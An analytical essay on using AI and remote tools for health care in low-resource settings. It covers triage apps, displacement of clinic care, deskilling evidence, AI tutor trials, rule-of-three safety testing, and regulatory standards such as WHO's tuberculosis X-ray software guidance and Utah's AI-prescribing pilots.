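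Britain's NHS 111 website triages patients with a fixed set of questions. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared it with ChatGPT and Gemini on ten written cases. The website flagged some emergencies on its first page and asked 8 to 22 questions about the other cases. ChatGPT asked one question in total, and Gemini asked none. Together, the three tools gave the right advice in 27 of 30 answers, but the written cases already contained the important facts. A real patient who types "I feel dizzy" hasn't said whether one arm is weak or whether they skipped lunch, so a tool may need to ask.

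*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found that laypeople valued a chatbot that asked about their situation first, even when the questions delayed the answer by several turns. On a phone, though, waiting for a model to write each question would be tedious. A program can display a fixed question immediately, with buttons or recorded speech for people who can't read well.

A small model could match the patient's own description to a flowchart, and fixed rules could then choose the questions and the advice. The model could also explain the advice in simpler words. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot called TriageMD that similarly combines language models with flowcharts that clinicians have checked. The model could still choose the wrong flowchart, so the app should show the patient its interpretation of the description and ask whether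 it is right.

The app should also end with one clear instruction, such as "go to the clinic today", instead of a list of possible illnesses. A woman who is bleeding heavily in pregnancy must leave for care now, whatever the cause. The instruction also has to take into account where the patient is. If the nearest hospital is a day away, it should include when to set out and what to do on the journey.

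There is still little evidence on fixed tools that patients use alone. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found only four studies, all in rich countries. In the test of written cases that someone had once triaged wrongly, a digital symptom checker gave the right advice for 91%, but such cases can't show how patients would answer the checker's questions. A narrow tool also has to respond safely to questions outside its subject. If a user asks an app for pregnant women about a snakebite, the app should send her to the nearest clinic rather than let the model guess at a treatment.

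## Whether a remote or automated service adds to care or replaces it

An app for patients might give good advice to a villager with a fever who would otherwise have had none. It might also persuade her neighbour, who was about to catch the bus to the clinic, to stay at home. The neighbour's case is displacement, because he used the tool instead of better care. In the invented referral example, the tool stopped being worthwhile once about a third of its users were like him, so a health service needs some idea of the real share. (A ministry can also displace care by moving money from clinics to phones, even if no patient changes what they do.)

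Displacement differs from *false reassurance*, which happens when a tool's wrong answer leads someone to put off care they would have sought. Suppose a man plans to see a nurse in the morning if his chest still hurts, and an app tells him that night that he has strained a muscle. If the real cause is his heart, the delay could kill him. Displacement can do harm even when the tool's answer is right, because someone who skips the clinic also misses the examination and the blood test. A more accurate model would falsely reassure fewer people but might displace more care, because people would have more reason to trust it.

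*Loss of skill* is a decline in the health worker's own ability. If a nurse relies on a tool for a year and then does worse without it than she used to, this harms the patients she sees when the phone is broken or its battery is flat.

Nobody seems to have measured these effects for a local model. The closest evidence comes from telemedicine, where doctors treat patients by phone or video. Like a local model, telemedicine is easier to reach than a clinic but offers less. But its advice comes from a trained doctor, so it is better evidence of how people use such a service than of how safe a small model would be.

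### How many remote visits are new

Some American companies let people with a cough or sore throat consult a doctor remotely without having seen that doctor before. Ashwood, Mehrotra and colleagues (2017) used insurance claims from over 300,000 patients in 2011–13 to estimate that about 12% of remote visits for such illnesses replaced a visit to another provider, and that the other 88% were new, meaning the patient would otherwise not have seen anyone. A remote visit cost less than a trip to a doctor's office, but the new visits raised spending on these illnesses by $45 a year per user.

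A displaced share of 12% would be well below the limit in the invented example. But most coughs and sore throats get better on their own, so many of the new visits may have done little good. In a village where children die of untreated pneumonia, new visits could be worth far more. Displacement could also do more damage there, because the Americans who skipped the doctor's office still spoke to a doctor.

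The share of new visits varies a lot between services. KFF Health News' *Are Virtual Doctor Visits Really Cost-Effective?* reports that an earlier study by RAND, an American research organisation, found that 58% of visits to walk-in clinics inside shops were new. The clinics therefore replaced other care much more often than the remote service did.

Remote visits add much less when patients' usual doctors provide them. *The volume of outpatient office visits did not increase* compares groups of medical specialties by how much they used telemedicine. In the groups that used it more, total visits stayed the same or fell slightly, so remote visits must mostly have replaced in-person visits. *Use telehealth as needed*, a study of older Americans in one care system, also found that patients and doctors used one in place of the other.

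The number of available doctors probably explains much of the difference. A clinic doctor on a video call can't see another patient in person at the same time, whereas a telemedicine company adds doctors. A local model is more like the company because it can answer questions at any hour without using a clinician's time, so I expect most of its use to add to existing care rather than replace it. But there is also no limit on how many people it could draw away from clinics.

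The type of illness also matters. *Geographic disparities in telemedicine mental health use* found that remote mental health visits for Texans on Medicaid seemed to add to existing care rather than replace it. This may be because people needed help they hadn't been getting.

A study in Israel gives a better idea of what easier access causes. After the first COVID-19 lockdown, when most of the country had reopened, some patients had better access to remote care than others. In *The Impact of Increased Access to Telemedicine*, Zeltzer, Einav and colleagues (2021) compared how primary care changed for the two groups from before the lockdown to after it. Better access led to 3.5% more primary care visits, but each episode of illness cost 5% less, so patients used slightly fewer resources overall.

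*The Impact of Telemedicine on Medicare Utilization, Spending, and Quality, 2019–22* (Nakamoto, 2024) compared older Americans in health systems that used telemedicine heavily with those in systems that used it little. In 2021–22, patients in the heavy-use systems had 2.2% more outpatient visits, 2.7% fewer emergency visits for problems other than COVID-19, and 1.6% higher spending. The fall in emergency visits suggests that easier access to a doctor may sometimes prevent a crisis, or at least give people an alternative to the emergency department. But health systems that use telemedicine heavily may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the Israeli study.

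### What a doctor misses from a distance

A doctor on the phone can't listen to a chest or press on a painful stomach. Zeltzer and colleagues found that remote visits led to slightly fewer prescriptions and more follow-up visits, mostly with the same doctor. We would expect this if diagnosis took longer without an examination. When they looked at specific conditions, they found no evidence of missed diagnoses or worse health.

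The results for children are similar. Casey, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Health Care Utilization With Telemedicine and In-Person Visits in Pediatric Primary Care*, studied 782,596 appointments in the United States. Somewhat more children returned for an in-person visit after remote appointments than after in-person ones, and slightly more went to an emergency department. There was no clear difference in hospital admissions.

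Comparisons that don't adjust for differences between patients can make remote care look dangerous. In *Healthcare Utilization Differences Among Primary Care Patients Using Telemedicine*, a study of American veterans, the unadjusted figures show 15.1 emergency visits per 1,000 in the week after an appointment for those who used video, against 11.2 for those who went only in person. Video users also had more hospital admissions (4.2 per 1,000 against 3.3). They saw their doctors more often too, which suggests that they may have been sicker to begin with.

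Remote care seems to come closest to an in-person visit when the doctor can learn most of what matters by talking. After the pandemic, telemedicine accounted for 43.8% of mental health visits in the study of medical specialties. Remote care also suits people who already have a diagnosis and need to keep taking medication. In Nakamoto's study, patients in the heavy-use systems took metformin (for diabetes) and statins (for cholesterol) more reliably. *Use telehealth as needed* concludes that remote care can fully replace in-person visits for healthier patients with simple needs, but that sicker patients should use it for first assessments, monitoring and follow-up.

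In all of these studies, a patient who needed an examination could usually get one. A Swedish company, Capio, made this especially easy by offering both online and office visits. According to *Health care utilization following “digi-physical” assessment compared to physical assessment*, patients of other online services who needed an examination had to start again with a new provider and pay twice. A villager who uses an offline app has to start again too, and the new provider may be a day's journey away. The good safety results for telemedicine in rich countries are therefore weak evidence about remote care where the follow-up visit may never happen. The Nigerian hotline trial will provide better evidence when its results are published.

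A local model on a health worker's phone avoids part of this problem, because the worker can examine the patient. A midwife can check a woman's knee reflexes and count her breaths before asking the model about magnesium sulfate. A pregnant woman alone with the same app can't test her own reflexes reliably and may not know that they matter.

### Whether health workers lose their skill

The best-known study of skill loss is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI program can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors performed without AI assistance after four Polish centres introduced such a program.

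*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the program arrived. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without the program. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

The Hospitalist reports that once the centres had the program, they chose at random which colonoscopies to do with it. So the detection rate didn't fall just because doctors saved the program for patients who were likely to have adenomas. But nobody randomised the comparison between the two periods, so the later patients may have been healthier, or something else may have changed at the centres. The fall was also larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that even very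 skilled doctors are vulnerable to skill loss, but an unusually high rate often falls back towards the average anyway. I think the study gives good reason to look for skill loss but is weak evidence of its size.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an AI program, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. A polyp is a growth on the bowel wall, which may or may not be an adenoma.

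| Share of colonoscopies with such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The program helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, their odds of finding a polyp were about the same as before it arrived (1.03 times as high, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.34), after Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors but not between their patients. So there was no clear sign that these doctors had lost skill or learned anything from the program. But some of them did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. The patients in that phase were also older, and so more likely to have polyps, and the doctors had gained well over a year of experience since the first phase, either of which could hide a small loss of skill.

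Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their work on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the effect may be temporary. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when they used AI. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI's mark may therefore search less thoroughly when there isn't one.

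A nurse with a local model would be more like the Polish doctors, using the tool for some patients and not for others. Suppose she recognises 40% of serious cases on her own and 70% with the tool, and that relying on it cuts her unaided rate by a fifth, to 32%. If the tool is available for a share *a* of her patients, her average is

0.70 × *a* + 0.32 × (1 − *a*)

Her average is higher than her original 40% whenever *a* is above about 21%. If the tool works nine times out of ten, her average is about 66%, and the loss of skill lowers it by less than one percentage point. On these invented numbers, loss of skill is a minor problem unless the tool often fails or the programme ends and leaves her without it.

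The formula leaves out the nurse's role in checking the tool's advice. If she has forgotten the usual penicillin dose, she is less likely to notice that the phone has displayed a tenth of it. With a small model, missing such an error could be the greater danger.

### Two AI tutors with opposite results

Education researchers have run randomised trials of AI tools that could either support or replace students' usual work. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce. For eight weeks, the researchers asked teachers in half of the classes to use Gemini, Google's cloud model, in two of the four weekly maths lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and then the class discussed it.

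Students in those classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others (95% interval 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move an average student up to about the 60th percentile. Google has an interest in the result, but an outside organisation wrote and ran the tests.

Stronger students gained the most. Google estimates that a student who began one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while one who began one standard deviation below gained only about 0.06. The average gain therefore overstates how much the weakest students benefited.

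Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, found the opposite at the University of Maryland. They randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI tutor to their courses in autumn 2025 (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Among classes taking the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in those with the tutor. Students' recorded participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, was 0.90 standard deviations lower. The grade difference was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to university as for other students.

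Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor may have replaced the effort through which students learn. About 74% of requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 11% were for practice or test preparation. Students who used it were also more likely to say they asked their instructors fewer questions than were classmates who didn't use it.

This would be a worrying precedent for health tools, but hardly anyone used the tutor. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students who had access tried it, and about 40% of those used it just once. If the whole fall in grades came from the students who used it, their grades must have fallen by an average of

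0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations

That would move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. The same calculation for participation gives 6 standard deviations, which is absurd. Displaced effort among users can't explain results this large.

Something else about the classes must have been different. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few who graded strictly or set less online work could have produced much of the gap by chance. The official tutor may also have encouraged students to use other chatbots, which the study couldn't observe. The university's provost, who is also one of the researchers, says in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) that the study has no clear findings. The university has held off on offering the tutor to everyone.

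*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a school trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor built into the Khan Academy practice website. Nearly all students tried it, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. As one would normally expect with so little use, their gains were about the same as those from using the website without AI.

The teachers' role more plausibly explains the success in Sierra Leone. Gemini replaced part of the usual maths lessons, but teachers decided what students would do with it. Students simply asked for answers in only 5% of conversations, and Gemini gave direct solutions in only 2% of its messages. At Maryland, only two instructors ended the term with the tutor set to guide students towards an answer rather than give it to them.

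The alternatives were also very different, since the Maryland students already had professors and other chatbots. But that can't be the whole explanation, because *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI also helped at universities. Instructors in that trial designed AI tools for their own courses, and most made students attempt a problem before seeing the answer. Scores on supervised exams without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, and course participation didn't clearly change. I trust this trial more than the Maryland result because it covered 7,200 students and tested them without AI, but it doesn't show which feature of the tools helped.

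Short-term experiments don't support a general rule that AI displaces effort. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* describes one in which 334 university students prepared for an economics test with a textbook, either alone or with an AI tutor. Those with the tutor learned more and didn't put less effort into reading.

All of these tutors were cloud models, so their results can't show that a small local model would teach or advise as well. The results do suggest that a health service should decide when and how its workers will use a local model, rather than just install it.

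### How a programme can measure displacement

Before the app launches, interviewers can ask households about their most recent illness, what they did about it, in what order and at what time of day. If only 10% of people with a fever currently go to a clinic, the app can't draw many fever patients away from clinics. The share could still be higher among the app's users, because people who own a good phone are probably more able to afford the clinic.

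After launch, the app can ask users what they would have done without it. This is easy to do, but people often don't know, and some will give the answer they think the programme wants. The time of each use also helps show whether the app is replacing care. Someone who asks a question at 2 a.m., when the clinic is closed, couldn't have gone there instead, though they might cancel a visit planned for the morning.

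A better method is to introduce the app in villages in random order and compare clinic visits between those that have it and those that don't yet. Comparing visits before and after the launch could be misleading. *Maintaining ambulatory care capacity through telemedicine during wartime* describes an Israeli hospital where, during twelve days of war in June 2025, in-person visits fell by about 20,000 from the same days a year earlier, while remote visits rose by about 6,000. Someone who didn't know about the war might have attributed the drop to telemedicine.

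Even a fair comparison can hide displacement, because a good app also sends people to the clinic who would otherwise have stayed at home. The calculation has to add those visits back:

displaced share = (fall in clinic visits + visits the app prompted) ÷ number of times people used the app

Suppose people make 200 clinic visits per 1,000 residents in villages without the app and 182 in villages with it, where they also use the app 150 times. The difference of 18 visits suggests that 12% of app uses replaced a clinic visit. But if 12 of the 182 visits happened only because of the app's advice, the app replaced 30 visits, or 20% of uses. To find this out, clinic staff would have to ask patients why they came. The programme should also count visits for serious illness separately, since fewer visits for colds may be a benefit.

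If a ministry has already given every village the app, it can copy the Israeli approach and compare areas with more and less access to it, before and after the launch. This is less reliable than assigning access at random, because areas with good access may have been changing in other ways.

To detect false reassurance, the programme has to contact people whom the app told to stay at home and find out whether they got worse, because clinic visits alone won't reveal it. The programme can also compare how long seriously ill patients waited before coming to the clinic in villages with and without the app. Interviewers need to visit households as well, because some of the worst cases will be people who died at home and never appeared in clinic records. Such cases may be rare, so the check has to cover thousands of users.

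The programme can detect loss of skill by testing health workers with the phone switched off, before launch and about every six months afterwards. Written cases or actors posing as patients would avoid putting anyone at risk. Workers who haven't received the tool yet should take the same tests, because people tend to get better at a job with practice, and without this comparison the programme would not notice if the tool slowed that improvement.

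## Whether the safety standard should depend on the alternative

A ministry that has measured an app's benefits, harms and displacement still has to decide how safe the app must be. It can use a *relative standard*, which the app passes if patients do better with it than under the baseline. Or it can set a *safety floor*, a requirement that applies whatever the baseline is, such as never recommending a dose above the national maximum. The choice matters most for an app that makes serious mistakes but would still improve on current care, because it would pass a relative standard but fail a strict enough floor.

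### The argument for a relative standard

The argument has four steps:

1. What matters about a tool is the difference it makes to people's health.
2. Where care is bad, even a tool that makes many mistakes can improve people's health.
3. Withholding such a tool is also a choice, and some people come to harm because of it.
4. The tool should therefore face a lower bar where care is bad than where care is good.

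Vota (2025) writes in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?* that in many low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), the choice is between care with AI and no care at all. He thinks that withholding AI there will soon be as hard to defend as denying people any other life-saving treatment.

*We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied* (Rowe, 2026) makes a similar argument about Britain. Rowe puts the diagnostic error rate in primary care at 10–15% and asks why the possibility of error should disqualify a chatbot but not a family doctor. He thinks that for people who turn to AI because of long waits, it should be compared with no access to care.

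They are right that nobody should demand a tool that never errs, since no clinic would meet that standard. But Vota relies on evidence about much stronger models, including a Microsoft system that he says diagnosed four times as accurately as physicians. That evidence doesn't show how well a model as small as the one in MAM-AI would perform. His conclusion also applies only where AI "demonstrably outperforms available alternatives", and nobody has yet demonstrated that for a local model used with patients.

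### Mistakes about the baseline

Rowe's own figures show how easy it is to misjudge the alternative. He reports that one in seven people in the UK use a chatbot instead of seeing their doctor, a quarter of them because of waiting times. The other three-quarters had different reasons, so many of them could probably have seen a doctor. He also cites a finding that one in five people who used AI for health advice decided against seeing a professional because of the chatbot's advice. Rowe takes this as a reason to improve chatbots, but it is also a sign that they replace some professional care, which a comparison with "no access" leaves out.

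Someone who didn't know how well Rwanda's community health workers judge referrals could make the same mistake in a village by giving them a tool that made their decisions worse.

This is a good reason to measure the baseline before applying a relative standard, but not to ignore it. A ministry that rejects every app with an error rate above 1% is also assuming that people will be no worse off without the app. If nurses in its clinics make the same kinds of errors in 4% of cases, that assumption may be wrong.

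A baseline can also improve, as when a clinic gets its first clinical officer. In principle a relative standard accounts for this, because the comparison changes with the baseline, but a regulator usually makes the comparison only once, so the app can stay in use after the baseline has improved.

### Harm done and harm left alone

Suppose nurses in some rural clinics choose a seriously harmful treatment in 40 of every 1,000 consultations, and using a local model reduces that to 25. (These numbers are invented.) The model might have prevented 25 of the original 40 errors but caused ten new ones, harming ten patients who would have been fine without it.

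Many people think that causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one. If each harm the model causes counts *m* times as much as one it prevents, then

net gain per 1,000 consultations = 25 − 10 × *m*

The model is worth having if *m*, how many times as bad it is to cause a harm as to fail to prevent one, is below 2.5. Someone who sets *m* at 3 should reject the model, even though it reduces the total harm.

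But the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it is less clear here, because a nurse who gives the wrong drug from memory also causes harm, and the ministry employs her. The health service therefore causes the 40 errors just as it causes the ten new ones. The objection is stronger for an app that patients use alone. If the app leads a man to take a dangerous drug when he would otherwise have waited and recovered, it has caused him harm rather than failed to prevent it.

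### Developers who prefer weak oversight

A lower safety standard in poor countries could attract companies that want to avoid a higher standard elsewhere. Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, warns that differences between national rules create conditions for this, particularly for AI diagnostic tools in poorer countries with limited regulatory infrastructure.

Vota has since become more cautious. In a later article on ICTworks, the website he co-founded, he still holds that refusing to use AI has an ethical downside. But he complains that people now use urgent need to justify expanding unproven tools. He also thinks WHO's advice on regulating medical AI is about the most that regulators in most poorer countries can currently enforce.

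A relative standard requires more evidence than a fixed minimum does, because somebody has to measure how patients fare without the tool as well as with it. A company that cites the shortage of doctors but skips this comparison hasn't met the standard.

A regulator with three staff can enforce some minimum requirements much more easily than a relative standard, which compares an app with what patients would have without it. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether an app blocks doses above a listed maximum, but finding out whether patients do better with the app may take a trial. Regulators are therefore often least able to apply a relative standard in places where the case for one is strongest because the alternative is poor.

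### Why rare harms are hard to rule out

Neither standard is much use if nobody can measure the harm. In Ren's test of MAM-AI, the reviewing model confirmed no dangerous answers among 312. A simple calculation shows how much this proves. If the true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* answers is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one that would produce a clean test only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately

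*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 312 answers it gives 0.96%, or about 10 dangerous answers in every 1,000. The same rule shows how large a clean test has to be:

| To show that dangerous answers are rarer than | Answers needed, with none dangerous |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

The rule assumes that the judge notices every dangerous answer. When Ren compared the AI judge with doctors, it caught 68% of other failings. If it caught the same share of dangerous answers, the 312 cases would count as about 212, and the limit would rise to 1.4%. The test cases must also resemble the ones the nurse will meet. If none of them involves a jaundiced newborn, a clean result doesn't show whether the model would recommend the wrong antibiotic for one.

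Showing that a model is safer than the alternative takes fewer test answers when the alternative is more dangerous. To show that a model's answers are dangerous less than 4% of the time, testers need 75 answers with no dangerous ones among them (3 ÷ 0.04). If nurses make dangerous errors once in 1,000 cases, testers need 3,000 such answers to show that the model does better. However, this compares the model's answers with nurses' decisions, and a nurse using the model may ignore a bad answer or misapply a good one.

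Trials of real decisions follow the same pattern. A trial needs about 2,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40 harmful treatments per 1,000 to 25, and about 47,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 1 per 1,000 to 0.5. Both numbers would be higher if the trial assigned whole clinics to one group or the other, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results.

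A small team can't verify before release that a model meets a safety standard such as "no more than one dangerous answer in 10,000." But an expert can read a fixed rule and confirm that it blocks a particular kind of error. The team can find rare errors that no rule covers only by continuing to check after release, which is harder when the model runs offline.

### What existing rules do

Regulators already take alternatives into account. In an emergency, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can apply a lower standard and authorise a medical product it hasn't approved. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires, among other things, that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. The authorisation ends when the government ends the emergency declaration it was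 based on.

WHO's minimum requirements for tuberculosis tests, which Kohli and colleagues described, work similarly. *Target product profile for tuberculosis diagnosis and detection of drug resistance* (2024) tells developers what kinds of test health services need. It replaces requirements from 2014, and WHO means it to guide the next five years of development. WHO says the update moves towards technologies that are "less sensitive but more accessible", but its strict limit on false alarms is the same for every kind of test and so works as a safety floor. The profile also gives optimal values, so developers who meet the minimum still have something to aim for.

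WHO has since done the same for tests used to screen people who haven't sought care. Its 2025 profiles describe three types of screening tool for different settings and, according to the trade publication Dark Daily, set maximum prices of $2 or $3 per test, depending on the type. Price belongs in a relative standard because a very accurate test that a clinic can't afford leaves its patients no better off than they would be without it.

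Some rules for medical software work in the opposite direction and are strictest where the user has the least training, which is often where the alternatives are worst. Xu describes FDA guidance, updated in 2026, under which some decision-support software doesn't count as a medical device. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the advice. A specialist may be able to do this easily, but a community health worker may not, and a patient alone almost certainly can't.

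That strictness is reasonable because an untrained user catches fewer errors. But clinics where the alternative is bad often also have nobody who can check the AI's answers. The bad alternative favours a lower safety standard, while the lack of checking favours a higher one. Xu also doubts that language models can meet the condition at all, because a model can cite a real document that doesn't support its claim. MAM-AI lets the nurse open the cited page, but this helps only if she has time to read it.

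### Software that reads chest X-rays

WHO's clearest use of a relative standard for AI concerns tuberculosis. Software can score a digital chest X-ray for how likely the person is to have the disease. The health service picks a threshold, and people who score above it get further tests. In 2021, WHO recommended that such programs "may be used in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation was conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

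According to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, its experts reached this decision by reviewing independent evaluations of three programs, without knowing which brand was which. The evaluators had tested the programs on X-rays that the developers never had access to. Each program's threshold was set so that it caught 90% of people with tuberculosis, and at that setting the experts found little difference in false alarms between the programs and human readers.

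The experts also considered who would read the X-rays in practice. Many places have few or no radiologists, so doctors without special training often read them. The readers in the evaluations were probably better than these doctors, so the experts concluded that comparing the software with them might understate how much it would help.

Still, WHO's recommendation covers only programs that outside testing has shown to be no worse than the three its experts reviewed in 2020, so a program doesn't qualify just by being better than nothing. Comparing every new program with those same three keeps the standard from gradually falling. Suppose a regulator started with a program that had 90% sensitivity and allowed each new one to be 5 percentage points less sensitive than the last one it approved. After three rounds, the minimum would have fallen to 75%. With a fixed reference, it would stay at 85%.

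The software also can't detect lung diseases other than tuberculosis. This limitation matters if the software replaces a radiologist who might have noticed a tumour, but not if nobody would otherwise have read the X-ray.

The setting also matters because it affects how common tuberculosis is among the people tested. Suppose the software tests 1,000 people, catches 90% of cases, and correctly clears 70% of people without the disease. WHO says 10–20% of people typically have tuberculosis when clinics test those who come in with symptoms or other risk factors, compared with under 5% when health workers screen the general population.

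| Who gets the X-ray | People with tuberculosis | Cases the software flags | False alarms | Share of flagged people who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People coming to a clinic | 150 | 135 | 255 | 35% |
| General population | 20 | 18 | 294 | 6% |

A health service can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but then it misses more cases. WHO's guideline has a section on calibrating the software locally. Scott et al. (2025) point out in a clinical evaluation of such software that the right threshold for people in the community is still unclear. The same division of work would suit local language models, since an international body could test a model once and each country could decide how to use it.

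WHO kept the recommendation in its 2025 guideline on tuberculosis and other illnesses. In June 2025 it also approved six programs for this use, as EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports. By then, developers had released new versions of the original three.

The argument for judging a tool against the available alternative is stronger for the X-ray program than for MAM-AI. A person wrongly flagged by the X-ray program should get a laboratory test before any treatment, so a false alarm usually wastes only time and money. If MAM-AI suggests the wrong drug, the patient may be given it without any further check. The X-ray program is also easier to test, because it answers one question and evaluators can use thousands of stored images with known answers, while a nurse can ask MAM-AI almost anything.

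### Utah's staged oversight

A regulator can supervise a tool closely at first and relax the supervision as evidence builds up, instead of deciding everything before release. Utah is trying this by signing agreements with companies to suspend particular rules for a limited time. Two of its pilots let AI prescribe drugs.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the newer pilot, run by Nolla Health. Adults with acne send photos of their face and answer questions, and the software chooses from a list of approved creams and gels. It doesn't treat severe acne or prescribe pills. The other company, Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including ones for diabetes and high blood pressure. Patients pay $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

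In both pilots, physicians first approve each prescription before it goes out and later review prescriptions after the software has issued them. If the physicians would have caught any harmful prescription and found none, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of harmful prescriptions at each stage.

| Stage | Number reviewed | The true rate of harm could still be |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla, approval beforehand | 100 patients | 3% |
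| Nolla, daily review afterwards | 500 patients | 0.6% |
| Doctronic, approval beforehand | 250 requests per group of drugs | 1.2% |
| Doctronic, review afterwards | 1,000 requests per group of drugs | 0.3% |

Nolla's physicians check only a weekly sample after the second stage. A stage of a hundred patients may be long enough for an acne cream, where most mistakes cause a rash or do nothing, but it would be far too short for magnesium sulfate, where a mistake can stop a woman's breathing. The length of each stage should depend on how bad an error could be. Reviewing a case afterward also protects only later patients, unless the physician finds the error in time to call the patient affected.

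Nolla's chief executive defends the pilot partly by saying that it will help people who would otherwise go without care. Utah made a more careful version of this argument for Doctronic. Critics wanted the software to see each patient's full medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) responds that other ways of renewing a prescription often don't meet that standard either. Pharmacists can issue emergency refills from their own dispensing records, and busy clinics may approve renewals with little individual review. The memorandum also cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and argues that a strict requirement could exclude many of them.

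The office admits that this comparison is "not a complete defense". A pharmacist can talk to the customer face to face and may remember them, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. Records also matter most for long-term illnesses, which are the ones Doctronic handles. The office had little data on how carefully clinics review renewals, so it was comparing the software with a poorly measured baseline. If a new tool only has to match the most careless existing route, the standard could also fall over time.

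So the office recommended a mixture. Doctronic would have to encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, but patients could decline both. For riskier drugs, the office proposed fixed limits:

- The software could no longer renew flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms.
- Patients on certain drugs that prevent blood clots would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and a single worrying answer would send the case to a physician.
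- They would also need to see a physician after about 90 days.

The office also objected to terms of service that limited the company's liability to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Its 2026 agreement with Nolla bars the company from excluding liability for physical harm caused by the software's output. In a comment on Vota's article, Chris Zielinski worried that patients can seek redress for a human's error but perhaps not for an AI's. The agreement partly addresses this worry, but a patient harmed by a free model that anyone can download may have nobody to sue.

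In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for the Doctronic pilot to be suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because physicians were still approving every renewal. It added that Doctronic must report monthly and that the state can change or cancel the pilot.

The early results prove little. Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 renewal requests from January to September and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. The software may have been suitably cautious, or it may have been unable to handle most requests. Doctronic says there were no adverse events and the software agreed with human doctors 97% of the time. Even if physicians had followed up every completed renewal and found no harm, the true rate of harm could still be 0.5% or more.

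Staged oversight needs physicians, and remote clinics lack them. Zielinski asks what the staffing benefit is if a physician has to be present whenever anyone uses AI. But most of the reviewing happens at the beginning, and one set of reviews can serve every clinic that later uses the same model. A ministry could run the early stages in clinics with internet access, where physicians elsewhere can read the model's advice each day, and then copy the model to clinics without internet access. Patients in the remote clinics may be sicker, so supervisors would still need to check a sample of those clinics' cases.

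### Three standards applied to one app

The invented clinics, which handle 100,000 consultations a year, show how the choice of standard affects patients. Nurses choose a harmful treatment 4,000 times a year without the app and 2,500 times with it. Adding a fixed dose check to the app would cut this to 2,000. After two years, the ministry replaces the nurses with clinical officers, who make 1,500 such errors a year without the app. With the original app they make 2,200, because they accept some of its bad suggestions.

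Under a relative standard applied once, the ministry approves the original app and never reviews it again. Under a safety floor of 10 harmful treatments per 1,000 consultations, it rejects the app. Under a combined standard, it requires the dose check, then compares the app with the baseline and approves it for two years. When the approval expires, the ministry repeats the comparison and withdraws the app because the clinical officers do better without it.

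| Standard | Harmful treatments in years 1–2 | In years 3–4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative standard, applied once | 5,000 | 4,400 | 9,400 |
| Safety floor on the overall rate | 8,000 | 3,000 | 11,000 |
| Dose check, relative standard and expiry date | 4,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 |

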